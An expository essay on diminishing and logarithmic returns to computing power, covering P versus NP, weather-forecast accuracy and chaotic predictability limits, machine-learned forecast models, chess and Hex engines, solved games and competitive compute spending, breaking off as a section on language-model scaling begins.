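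### Would a proof that P = NP still matter?

Whether P equals NP does not determine whether NP problems can be solved in practice. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, or differ from NP while solvers and neural networks still handle the cases people care about. He uses the name "Optiland" for a world with most of the practical benefits of P = NP but with secure cryptography, and he argued in 2022 that AI was leading towards it.

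In 2022 his example of a missing capability was a program that could fill in the details of the informal proofs in one of his research papers and check them, which he thought was a long way off. By November 2026 AI systems were finding proofs themselves, which led him to ask what P = NP would still add.

He suggests part of an answer in his post of 3 December, where he writes that an efficient algorithm for NP problems would "optimize everything" and speed up work such as curing diseases. The two posts are compatible if P = NP would mainly speed up things that AI can already do, and a large enough speedup would be valuable in itself. William Gasarch, who writes the blog with him, replied that such an algorithm would first break the codes that protect computer systems, and doubted that civilization would come through the transition in good shape.

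Prediction is another possible answer to Fortnow's question. If P = NP with a practical algorithm, a computer could find the shortest fast program that reproduces a given dataset, which no current method is guaranteed to do. This would be a usable version of the search behind Solomonoff induction. Neural networks already find much of the structure in data, so nobody knows how much better the predictions would be.

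Fortnow believes that P and NP differ, but doesn't expect people or AI to prove it in his lifetime. A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network, and he sees no good way to do that. A reader named Patrick objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. He cited Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Proving it also required excluding infinitely many possibilities, and mathematicians eventually did so with techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed the problem. Fortnow's 2022 forecast about proofs was too cautious, which is a reason to take the objection seriously. But even a proof that P and NP differ would not change how fast the solvers run.

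## Weather forecasting: steady gains from exponentially more computing

The limits on guarantees for 3-SAT and Max-Cut are theorems about the hardest possible inputs. Weather forecasting has no comparable theorem, but anyone can measure a forecast's error a few days later. The US weather service has records of its forecast errors since the 1970s and of its computers since the 1950s, so researchers can compare the two.

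### How a computer makes a forecast

A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each one. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate the current state of every box by combining the previous forecast with new measurements. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the leading global models, uses about 60 million measurements every six hours, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2025).
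2. Use the laws of physics to calculate how each box will change over a few minutes, given its own state and that of its neighbours.
3. Repeat step 2 until the end of the forecast.

In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe a version of ECMWF's model with about 900 million boxes and time steps of 450 seconds, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps.

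Boxes 9 km wide are too large to show a single cloud, so the program uses simplified formulas for the average effect of clouds. Smaller boxes reduce the need for such formulas and show mountains and coasts more accurately, but they require more computation. Halving the length, width and height of every box gives eight times as many boxes, and so about eight times the computation per time step. The program usually also needs shorter steps, because air crosses a smaller box sooner, so the total computation can rise 16-fold. When ECMWF halved the horizontal spacing of its ensemble forecasts from 18 km to 9 km in 2023, the computation rose eightfold. Four times as many columns of air and twice as many steps would account for this.

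A 2016 upgrade had already narrowed the boxes in ECMWF's main forecast from 16 km to 9 km. Along with other improvements made then, it allowed forecasts up to half a day further ahead, according to ECMWF's *New forecast model cycle brings highest-ever resolution*.

Nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere, so forecasters also run the program many times from slightly different starting states. This set of forecasts is called an ensemble. If it rains in 15 of 50 runs, the forecast chance of rain is 30%. As with the simulated days of traffic in route planning, more runs make this figure more precise but cannot correct an error that all the runs share.

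### What each tenfold increase has bought

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared performance with computing power in five fields. In each field they fitted a straight line of the form

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power),

where b is the change that goes with each tenfold increase in computing power.

The weather data come from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which includes the US weather service. The average error in temperature forecasts made three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. NOAA's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. On the fitted line, the error is 5.00 °F at a billion operations per second and falls by 0.33 °F with each tenfold increase in computing power. A computer a million times as fast therefore corresponds to an error of about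 3.0 °F.

| Measure of performance | Observations | Change per tenfold increase | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature error, three days ahead | 22 | −0.33 °F | 94% |
| Temperature error, seven days ahead | 18 | −0.30 °F | 73% |
| Chess rating | 31 | +242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go rating | 104 | +246 Elo points | 49% |
| Accuracy of predicted protein structures (0–100) | 5 | +6.7 points | 87% |
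| Success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells | 33 | +43 percentage points | 85% |

The last column is the share of the differences in performance that the line accounts for. Elo points measure playing strength, and a player 242 points ahead can expect to score about 80%.

In all five fields, performance improved by the same amount each time computing power grew by the same factor, as on the logarithmic curve. Thompson and colleagues note that economists usually assume instead that multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by a fixed factor.

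BP's figure of 43 percentage points per tenfold increase in computing power applies to success rates adjusted for oil becoming harder to find, an effect the study estimates at 14 points a year. The adjustment matters because BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which would add 228 points at that rate, and an unadjusted success rate cannot exceed 100%. The result is also based on a single company. The researchers had planned to include three others, but two had too few data and the third had implausible jumps in its success rate.

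### Did the computers cause the improvement?

A straight line will fit two steadily rising quantities well even if neither affects the other. The calendar year explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of NOAA's computing power. Anything else that improved steadily over the same decades, such as satellites or forecasting methods, would therefore fit the temperature errors about as well.

Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim mainly on experiments by the forecasters. NOAA can give a calculation two hours instead of the usual one-hour limit and check whether the forecast improves. If it does, NOAA has a reason to buy a computer that can finish the longer calculation in an hour. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Thompson adds that accuracy jumped when NOAA installed larger machines. This is good evidence that computing power has some effect on accuracy, but it does not show that computing power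 accounts for the whole 0.33 °F.

The study also compares changes in computing power between consecutive observations with changes in performance, which removes the shared trend. The effect on three-day forecasts falls to 0.21 °F per tenfold increase, and for forecasts four to seven days ahead it is too small to distinguish from zero. In chess the effect falls from 242 points to 93, and at BP from 43 percentage points to 22. In Go it falls only to 209. This test may understate the effect, because programmers can take years to make full use of a new machine.

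The protein result is the weakest. About 200 papers described entries to an international prediction contest, but the researchers could work out the computing power for only five systems. With so few systems, the 95% confidence interval around the 6.7-point estimate runs from about 2 to 11. Two of the five, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, introduced new methods as well as using far more computing.

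An appendix to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* reports a cleaner test, in which the prediction group Rosetta@home used more computing without changing its method. According to the text, each tenfold increase in computing brought a gain of 3% to 8%. But the regression table lists gains of 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1, which would be 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. For the hardest proteins, the kind in the main analysis, the gain was 0.3 points, less than a twentieth of the 6.7 points found when methods also changed.

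Programs elsewhere also appear to need redesigning to make use of faster computers. Thompson told MIT News that nobody simply moves an old program to a faster computer, because users must "constantly redesign their algorithms" to benefit from 10 or 100 times the power. Some redesigns also save computation. ECMWF's *Forecast upgrade innovates on single precision and ensemble resolution* describes a switch to storing most numbers with about half as many digits, which had a negligible effect on the forecasts. The same upgrade increased the number of layers in the ensemble forecasts from 91 to 137.

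The slopes in the table are therefore best read as the combined return from more computing and the methods it made possible. Running an unchanged program on a faster machine should yield a smaller gain.

### Where the straight line must bend

The temperature error was 3.0 °F in 2017. If each further tenfold increase in computing reduced it by 0.33 °F, nine increases would bring it down to 0.03 °F, and a tenth increase would make it negative, which is impossible.

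Thompson and colleagues also fitted a curve on which each tenfold increase removes the same percentage of the error, about 8%. It fits the records almost as well, explaining 92% of the variation compared with 94% for the straight line. The two give very different forecasts of future accuracy:

| Further tenfold increases | Error on the straight line | Error on the percentage curve |
|---|---|---|
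| 0 | 3.0 °F | 3.0 °F |
| 3 | 2.0 °F | 2.3 °F |
| 6 | 1.0 °F | 1.8 °F |
| 9 | 0.03 °F | 1.4 °F |

NOAA's computing power has grown tenfold about every five and a half years, so nine more tenfold increases would take about 50 years at that rate. Many forecasters have a nearer goal, a global model with grid boxes 1 km wide. Thompson and colleagues say this would need about 2,000 times as much computing, or 3.3 tenfold increases. The gain would be about 1.1 °F on the straight line and 0.7 °F on the percentage curve.

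Neither curve reflects the physics that limits forecasts. Even a perfect program would start from imperfect measurements, and the errors in them would grow as the forecast extends further ahead.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a simple model of moving air in which tiny differences in the starting state grew into very different outcomes. This sensitivity is a defining feature of chaotic systems.

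Suppose that the starting state has an error ε, and that errors grow exponentially at a rate λ per day. After t days the error is ε × e^(λt). Let Δ be the error at which the forecast becomes useless. The forecast horizon T is the time at which the error reaches Δ, so ε × e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by ε and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε).

*Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) puts the error growth rate λ at 0.2 to 0.4 per day for models of the atmosphere, and *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) measured 0.3 to 0.5 in forecasting models based on neural networks. At 0.35 per day, errors double about every two days. If the initial error is 1/32 of the level at which a forecast is useless, it reaches that level after five doublings, or about ten days. Each halving of the initial error adds about two days to the forecast.

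If each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the initial error by a constant factor, it would extend the forecast horizon by a constant number of days. The horizon would then grow logarithmically with computing power and have no ceiling. But reducing the initial error also takes better measurements, and a faster computer cannot supply missing data about the wind over an ocean.

The formula also assumes that errors grow at the same rate in structures of every size, but in the real atmosphere they grow faster in small ones. According to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026), errors doubled in about five days in early models of the global circulation, but Lorenz showed that they double in only a few minutes in structures as small as thunderstorms. Errors in small structures quickly reach their maximum and then spread to larger ones.

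*A New Theoretical Framework for Understanding Multiscale Atmospheric Predictability* (Sun and Zhang, 2020) explains why this creates a limit. Errors in swirls of air spread to larger swirls in roughly the time a swirl takes to turn. Swirls larger than about 400 km all take about the same time to turn. If smaller swirls did too, removing errors from smaller and smaller swirls would extend the forecast by the same amount of time at each step, without limit.

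The distribution of energy among swirls smaller than about 400 km implies that their turning time shrinks by a factor of about 1.6 each time their size halves. If removing the errors at 400 km extends the forecast by one unit of time, removing them at 200 km adds another 0.63 units, at 100 km another 0.40, and so on. The whole series sums to only 2.7 units, so even a perfect description of every swirl, down to the smallest, would extend the forecast by a finite time.

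A small change to the growth equation has the same effect. Suppose that the error grows each day by λε plus a constant b, which represents errors arriving from small scales. The horizon becomes

T = (1/λ) ln((λΔ + b)/(λε + b)).

As ε approaches zero, T approaches a ceiling of (1/λ) ln(1 + λΔ/b). The table compares the two formulas for λ = 0.35 and Δ = 1, with b chosen to put the ceiling at 15 days.

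| Initial error | Horizon without small-scale errors | Horizon with small-scale errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 9.9 days | 9.5 days |
| 1/320 | 16.5 days | 13.7 days |
| 1/3,200 | 23.1 days | 14.8 days |
| 1/32,000 | 29.6 days | 15.0 days |

### How far ahead the limit lies

Zhang and colleagues fitted an equation of this second kind to experiments with ECMWF's 9 km model. From each of six starting dates in 2015 and 2016, they ran ten forecasts with realistic differences in the starting state and ten with differences one-tenth as large. They counted a forecast as useful while its correlation with the observed weather pattern was at least 60%, a standard threshold. Forecasts with realistic differences were useful for about 10 days, and those with the smaller differences for 13 to 15 days. According to the fitted equation, reducing the differences further would add only hours or even minutes.

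The range of useful forecasts had grown from about 7 days to about 10 over the previous 30 years, so the remaining gain of up to 5 days would be large. Halving the current error in the initial conditions would provide about two of those days. For features under 200 km across, the limit is less than three days.

This estimate applies to the middle latitudes and assumes that forecast errors grow in the model as they do in the real atmosphere. One pair of runs with a different model on a 3 km grid gave similar results. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the methods and the experiments, according to *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020). The limit also depends on what people want to know. Averages over an ensemble can remain informative for about 23 days, even though no single run shows the right weather on a given day.

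*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) poses a more radical challenge. It uses GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the weather six hours ahead, then repeats the process from its own prediction. For 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim repeatedly adjusted the starting state to bring GraphCast's forecast closer to the weather that followed. This reduced the squared error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of runs with more precise arithmetic, forecasts stayed above the 60% correlation for 27.5 days.

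Vonich and Hakim could make these adjustments only because they already knew the outcome, so this is not yet a method of forecasting. Part of the improvement came from compensating for GraphCast's flaws. When they gave the same adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, another neural network, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They argue that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than theory suggests. That remains possible, because mere curve-fitting is not an obvious explanation for the improvement. A starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the month of weather it was adjusted to reproduce.

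Slow error growth in a neural network's forecasts is weak evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fact that tiny errors grow much more slowly in networks like GraphCast than in detailed physical models to training data that lack small, fast changes. The researchers tested this explanation on a simple chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on the complete data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables.

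Two weeks is still the best-supported estimate of how far ahead day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes can be predicted. A method that regularly predicted the weather further ahead than that, without knowledge of the outcome, would show that the estimate is too low.

### Forecasts learned from past weather

GraphCast and similar models forecast the weather with neural networks instead of solving the equations of physics. Developers train each network on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather to predict conditions 6 to 24 hours later. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. A later model, GenCast, produces ensembles, and in 2024 it beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures.

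ECMWF now runs its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics-based one. AIFS has been in regular use since February 2025 and is more accurate than the physics-based model for most variables and forecast lengths, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that a version that includes ocean waves reduced the error in wave height by about 10%, equivalent to roughly an extra day of warning.

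Once trained, these models need very little computing to run. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are up to 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based models. That comparison is between different kinds of chip, so energy may be a fairer measure. *Beyond Resolution* says AIFS uses about one-thousandth as much energy as a physics-based model.

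Training takes a lot of computing before the first forecast. GraphCast's training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's specialised chips, while a ten-day forecast takes under a minute on one. At one minute per forecast, training used as much chip time as 1.3 million forecasts. But if a physics-based forecast takes 1,000 times as much energy as a learned one, as with AIFS, training used only as much energy as about 1,300 physics-based forecasts. A centre that makes 50 forecasts twice a day would save that much energy in about 13 days. This estimate leaves out failed experiments and the large amount of computing used to reconstruct 40 years of weather.

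In a linear fit to NOAA's records, a 1,000-fold increase in computing power is associated with a reduction of about 1 °F in the three-day error. Learned models improved forecasts while using a thousandth of the energy, so extrapolating the historical trend would have overestimated how much computing better forecasts required. Experts had also underestimated what learning from data could do. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data would take 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a method that searches the past for days resembling today, whereas a neural network learns general patterns from far fewer examples.

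Taking more steps can make a learned forecast worse. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that predict 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours ahead. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each version repeatedly, the 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version, which takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. They attribute this to the rapid growth of small-scale errors, which the 1-hour version partly reproduces. Each step also adds its own error, which may explain part of the difference.

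The new models still depend on physics-based computing. Physical models helped produce the reconstructed weather used for training, and *AIFS* (2024) explains that learned models also take their starting states from physics-based systems. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite research in which physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than learned ones. Such extremes are rare or absent in the training data. Chen and colleagues found that four recent models, three of them purely learned, forecast well but did not reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors.

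A trained network does a fixed amount of calculation per forecast, so letting it run longer achieves nothing. Extra computing can go into larger ensembles, larger networks or more detailed training data. Larger networks may help less than they do in other fields, because there are only about 40 years of detailed global records and new ones can be collected only as the weather happens.

### What a better forecast is worth

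Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the United States. This estimate compares having forecasts with having none, so it does not measure the value of the next improvement. Hurricane forecasts are a more direct example of what improvement is worth. In 2016, the average error in an Atlantic hurricane's predicted position five days ahead was smaller than the two-day error had been in 1990. Zhang and colleagues say that this "may have saved billions of dollars", since it gives people three more days to prepare.

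The economists Jeffrey Shrader, Laura Bakkensen and Derek Lemoine estimated in 2023 that making US temperature forecasts 50% more accurate would save about 2,200 lives a year, because people would prepare better for heat and cold. If a 50% improvement means halving the three-day error of 2017, it would take about 35,000 times as much computing according to the straight line, or about 300 million times as much according to the percentage curve. A better forecasting method might need far less.

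A better forecast has practical value only if it changes what someone does. Suppose that protecting an orchard from frost costs $1,000, and that frost would destroy $10,000 of fruit if the trees were unprotected. The grower should protect the trees whenever the chance of frost exceeds 10%. Correcting a forecast from 8% to 12% would change the grower's decision, but correcting it from 60% to 70% would not. *Beyond skill scores* (2020) applies this comparison of costs and losses to traders in the French electricity market, and checks it against the value of forecasts calculated from real prices and demand.

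The cost of improvement depends on the price of computing. For decades that price fell quickly enough for NOAA to afford a tenfold increase every few years. If the price stopped falling and methods stayed the same, each further third of a degree would cost ten times as much as the one before. If one step cost $100 million, the next two would cost $1 billion and $10 billion. The $10 billion step would cost nearly a third of the estimated yearly value of all US forecasts.

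## Chess, Go and solved games: a ceiling at perfect play

In board games like chess and Go, which have no dice or hidden cards, each position has a definite result if neither player makes a mistake. A program that always achieves this result cannot do better against a perfect opponent, however much computation it adds.

### Searching a game tree

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and evaluates the positions it reaches, for example by counting each side's pieces. These positions form a tree, in which each position branches into all the positions reachable in one move. The program works backwards from the evaluations at the ends of the branches, assuming both players choose the best move available.

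Looking further ahead corrects errors in the evaluation. A program that only counts pieces gives White a good score after White's queen captures a pawn, even if Black can take the queen on the next move. Searching one move further reveals the loss.

The computation needed to look ahead grows exponentially with the number of moves. If there are always 10 possible moves, there are 10,000 sequences of four moves and a million sequences of six. Go has many more possible moves per turn than chess. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible sequences in chess and about 130,000 in Go.

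A program can skip many branches without changing its answer. Suppose White's first option leads to an equal position, and the program finds that Black can answer the second option by winning a rook. It can then reject the second option without examining Black's other replies. This method, alpha-beta search, works best when the program tries the strongest moves first. If each turn offers 10 possible moves, it can then look six moves ahead by evaluating about 2,000 positions instead of a million.

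Modern programs also skip moves that merely look bad, which risks mistakes but saves more time. *Useful data*, a collection of tests of the leading chess program Stockfish, lists how many positions different versions search from the start of a game. Going from depth 20 to depth 30 multiplied that number by 32 in Stockfish 10, but only by 10 in Stockfish 17. Depths in the two versions are not strictly comparable, because the newer one skips more moves.

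Monte Carlo tree search greatly improved Go programs after 2006. This method follows one line of play at a time and uses the results so far to choose the next, so it spends most of its computation on promising moves. AlphaZero combines it with a neural network that suggests moves and evaluates positions.

### What the choice of scale hides

Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If player A's rating is d points higher than player B's, A's expected score per game is

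1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. The odds in A's favour, meaning A's expected score divided by B's, are 10^(d/400). A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, as Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains.

In the historical chess records from the weather section, ratings rose by 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power. That multiplies the odds by about four, since 10^(242/400) ≈ 4. The table applies this rate to two players who differ only in computing power.

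| A's computation divided by B's | Elo lead | Odds | A's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 968 | 263 to 1 | 99.6% |

Elo rises with the logarithm of computation. The odds follow a power law, since they equal the ratio of the players' computation raised to the power 0.6. The expected score cannot exceed 100%, so its gains must shrink towards zero. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) makes the same conversion from Elo to a power law for programs trained on Connect Four and Pentago.

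The last column is the relevant one for someone who wants to beat a particular opponent. In July 2021 the best chess program had a rating of 3547, which was 665 points above the highest rating any human had reached. If the two rating scales are comparable, the program's expected score against that player was already 98%, so extra computation could add at most about two percentage points.

### Engines against themselves

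The historical records compare different programs from different years. To isolate the effect of computation, testers have a chess program (an engine) play a copy of itself that has more time.

In October 2021, rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* reported 35,750 games, most between copies of the same engine. The table shows how many Elo points three of the engines gained from each doubling of the average time per move.

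| Engine | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Draws, first and last match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 39%, 44% |
| Stockfish 11 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 65%, 76% |
| Stockfish 14 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 84%, 89% |

Fruit, the weakest of the three, gained about as much from the last doubling as from the first. Stockfish 14, the strongest, gained much less from every doubling. In another test, reported in the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, the engine Komodo 9.3 gained 144 points from the first doubling and 51 from the eighth, based on 3,000 games. In an earlier experiment by Ernst Heinz, the engine Fritz 6 played 17,150 games against itself, with one copy searching one move deeper than the other. The results showed diminishing returns with 95% statistical confidence.

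*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* went in the other direction, halving Stockfish 8's computation twelve times. The first four halvings lowered its rating by 97 points in total, and the last four by 899. The figures for each of the early halvings are rough, because chance alone can easily shift the result of a 100-game match by 20 points.

The same experiment shows how much computation better programs can save. Examining about 137,000 positions per move, Stockfish 8 had an estimated rating of 2977, higher than Garry Kasparov's when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, or about 36 billion in a three-minute move, which is more than 200,000 times as many. Some programs do more work than others to evaluate each position, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

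Draws make Elo gains understate how much more often the stronger player wins than loses. When Stockfish played a copy of itself that had eight times as much time, the copy won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434. This is a lead of 218 Elo points, or odds of about 3.5 to 1, although the copy won about 112 games for every one it lost.

Weaker programs can still gain steadily from more search. Alsakka (2026) tested an unchanged 14-megabyte chess network with different amounts of search. Its rating was 2448 without search, 2734 with 800 simulated lines of play per move and 2967 with 12,800. Each doubling from 800 to 12,800 added an average of 58 points, with no sign of levelling off. The network was far weaker than the best engines, so it had more room to improve.

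### Hex, from random moves to perfect play

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Draws are impossible. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so researchers can measure how far another program is from perfect play.

For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The largest networks had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and rated them by playing them against one another, with perfect play set at zero Elo.

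On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training computation stayed near the level of random moves at first, then rose by about 500 points per tenfold increase in computation, then levelled off at perfect play. On the rising part, a program with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. Jones points out that a simple model predicts this share. If each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time. The match may be a coincidence.

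Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Reaching perfect play on a 9 × 9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the same rate continued, an 11 × 11 board would take about six days and a 19 × 19 board nearly 100,000 years. More computation doesn't help a program on a board it already plays perfectly, but even a slightly larger board can require far more.

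Jones also varied how much the trained networks searched during play, from 1 to 512 positions per move. Strength rose with more search and then levelled off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) attributes the differences in some of these results entirely to search during play, because training was held fixed. Ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. Training is done only once, so more training is the better choice for a program that will play many games.

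### What "solved" means

A game is weakly solved if we know both the result of perfect play from the start and a strategy that achieves it. It is strongly solved if we know how to play perfectly from every position that can arise. A weaker kind of solution gives the result but no strategy. In Hex, for example, the first player can always win on an empty board of any size. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, since an extra piece is never a disadvantage. This proof doesn't give the winning moves.

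| Game | Possible positions | How it is solved | Result | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | strongly | draw | under a second |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | weakly | draw | dozens of computers, on and off from 1989 to 2007 |
| Othello | about 10²⁸ | weakly | draw | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions searched |

Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, needed to search only about one in every 7 billion possible positions. To prove that Black can at least draw, a program needs one good move for Black at each turn, but must consider every reply by White. It then does the same with the colours reversed. Takizawa reduced the game to 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and solved each with a modified version of an existing Othello program. At the speed Takizawa reports, the search would take a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years.

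A tic-tac-toe program on a supercomputer gets the same result against a perfect opponent as one on a phone. More computation may still help against an opponent who makes mistakes. Takizawa's program never loses from the starting position, but it isn't guaranteed to take advantage of an opponent's blunders. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) looks for strategies that improve the chance of beating a fallible player. Many drawn positions leave one player a single mistake away from a lost game, and a program can use extra computation to steer towards them.

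### How close chess engines are to perfect play

Nobody has solved chess. Takizawa suggests that it might be the next major game to be weakly solved, but that this may require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

Most experts expect perfect chess to end in a draw, and draws have become more common as players have improved. In the 1886 world championship match, 75% of the games had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches (*Lengthy Correspondence*, The Spectator, 2022). When the chess engine Stockfish plays itself from a position it evaluates as equal, the chance of a draw is nearly 100%, according to its documentation.

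Engines drew so often that they became hard to compare. According to Pohl in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, Stockfish's developers therefore began testing new versions from openings that favour one side, which was expected to reduce the draw rate from about 90% to about 50%. Each engine plays both sides of an opening, so neither benefits overall.

The Top Chess Engine Championship also chooses the openings for its finals, and *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) notes that the engines had almost no freedom to vary them. Draws fell from 81 out of 100 games in the 2019 finals to 36 in 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. In 11 of the first 25 pairs of games in 2026, listed in Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark*, the same colour won both games. This suggests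 that the opening decided those results, so the fall in draws doesn't mean that the engines got worse. Another five pairs had two draws.

Chess endings provide a more direct test, because tables of perfect play exist for all positions with up to seven pieces. Access to the tables for six pieces or fewer added about 16 Elo points to Stockfish 8 but only about 3 to Stockfish 15. The newer version probably plays these endings almost perfectly without the tables.

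But a high draw rate alone does not prove that play is nearly perfect. Two copies of an engine may overlook the same things, and a chess player can make small mistakes without losing. Stockfish 14 drew most of its games against copies with more time, but it still made mistakes serious enough to lose to Stockfish 17. The two engines played 35,840 pairs of games from fairly balanced openings, with about a minute per player per game. Stockfish 17 won 38% of the pairs and lost 0.4%.

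Stockfish 17's measured lead also depends on the openings. It was 72 Elo points with these openings and 164 with unbalanced ones. In games of about ten seconds per player, Stockfish 14 needed roughly six times as much time to match Stockfish 17, and in the one-minute games it needed about 16 times as much. As engines approach the ceiling, an older program needs more and more computation to make up for its weaknesses.

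In the forum thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026), Uri Blass estimated that doubling an engine's speed used to add about 70 points but now adds almost none for the top engines. He suggested that a larger board or rules without draws would make speed valuable again. The results for Hex support his suggestion about larger boards.

### Small advantages in a long match

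*Complexity no Bar to AI* supports its argument about small advantages in competition by comparing the chess engine Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. Komodo's expected score would be 94% per game. If there were no draws, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

An advantage of 94% to 6% is large, so the table also includes closer contests. It assumes no draws, a constant chance of winning, and games that don't affect each other. The second column shows how much extra computation would give each advantage, at 242 Elo points per tenfold increase.

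| Chance of winning a game | Extra computation | Chance of winning an 11-game match | 101 games | 1,001 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 39% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 900% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The stronger player's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of games, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. A player with any fixed advantage is therefore almost certain to win a long enough match, but a player with half the advantage needs about four times as many games to be equally likely to win. A player with a 51% chance of winning each game needs about 10,000 games to have a 98% chance of winning the match.

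A stronger player can reliably win a match even if some games are drawn. At the rates in the Stockfish test, the copy with eight times as much time would win a five-game match about 98% of the time and lose about 0.1% of the time. A longer match would stop helping the player with more time only if both players reached perfect play, so that every game was a draw.

The argument is strongest where the results of many similar contests add up, as in financial trading. It is much weaker for a company competing for a single contract, because a 51% chance of winning is hardly better than 50%.

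### When both rivals add computation

A contest rewards being better than the opponent. If the odds of winning depend only on the ratio of the two players' computation, as in the first table of this section, giving both players ten times as much leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose two equally matched firms compete for a contract worth $1 million, and ten times as much computation costs $100,000. If only one firm buys it, that firm's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, which is worth $300,000. If its rival has already bought it, buying raises the firm's chance from 20% to 50%, which is also worth $300,000. Each firm therefore gains by buying, whatever the other does. But if both buy, their chances return to 50% and each is $100,000 worse off than if neither had bought.

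Wins can become rare when every player adds computation, as in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. According to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, before strong engines existed, with 12 more wins than losses. In the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*, a player recalls a recent tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game. Players now make much better moves, but adding another computer is unlikely to help one of them win.

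## Language models: longer training and longer thinking

Developers can use extra computation to train a language model on more text or to let it write more before it answers, just as a Hex program can use extra computation in training or while choosing a move. Both methods have improved language models' results on many tasks. But longer thinking is limited because a wrong answer from a language model can look just like a right one, whereas the rules of Hex always determine the winner.

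### The scaling formula for training

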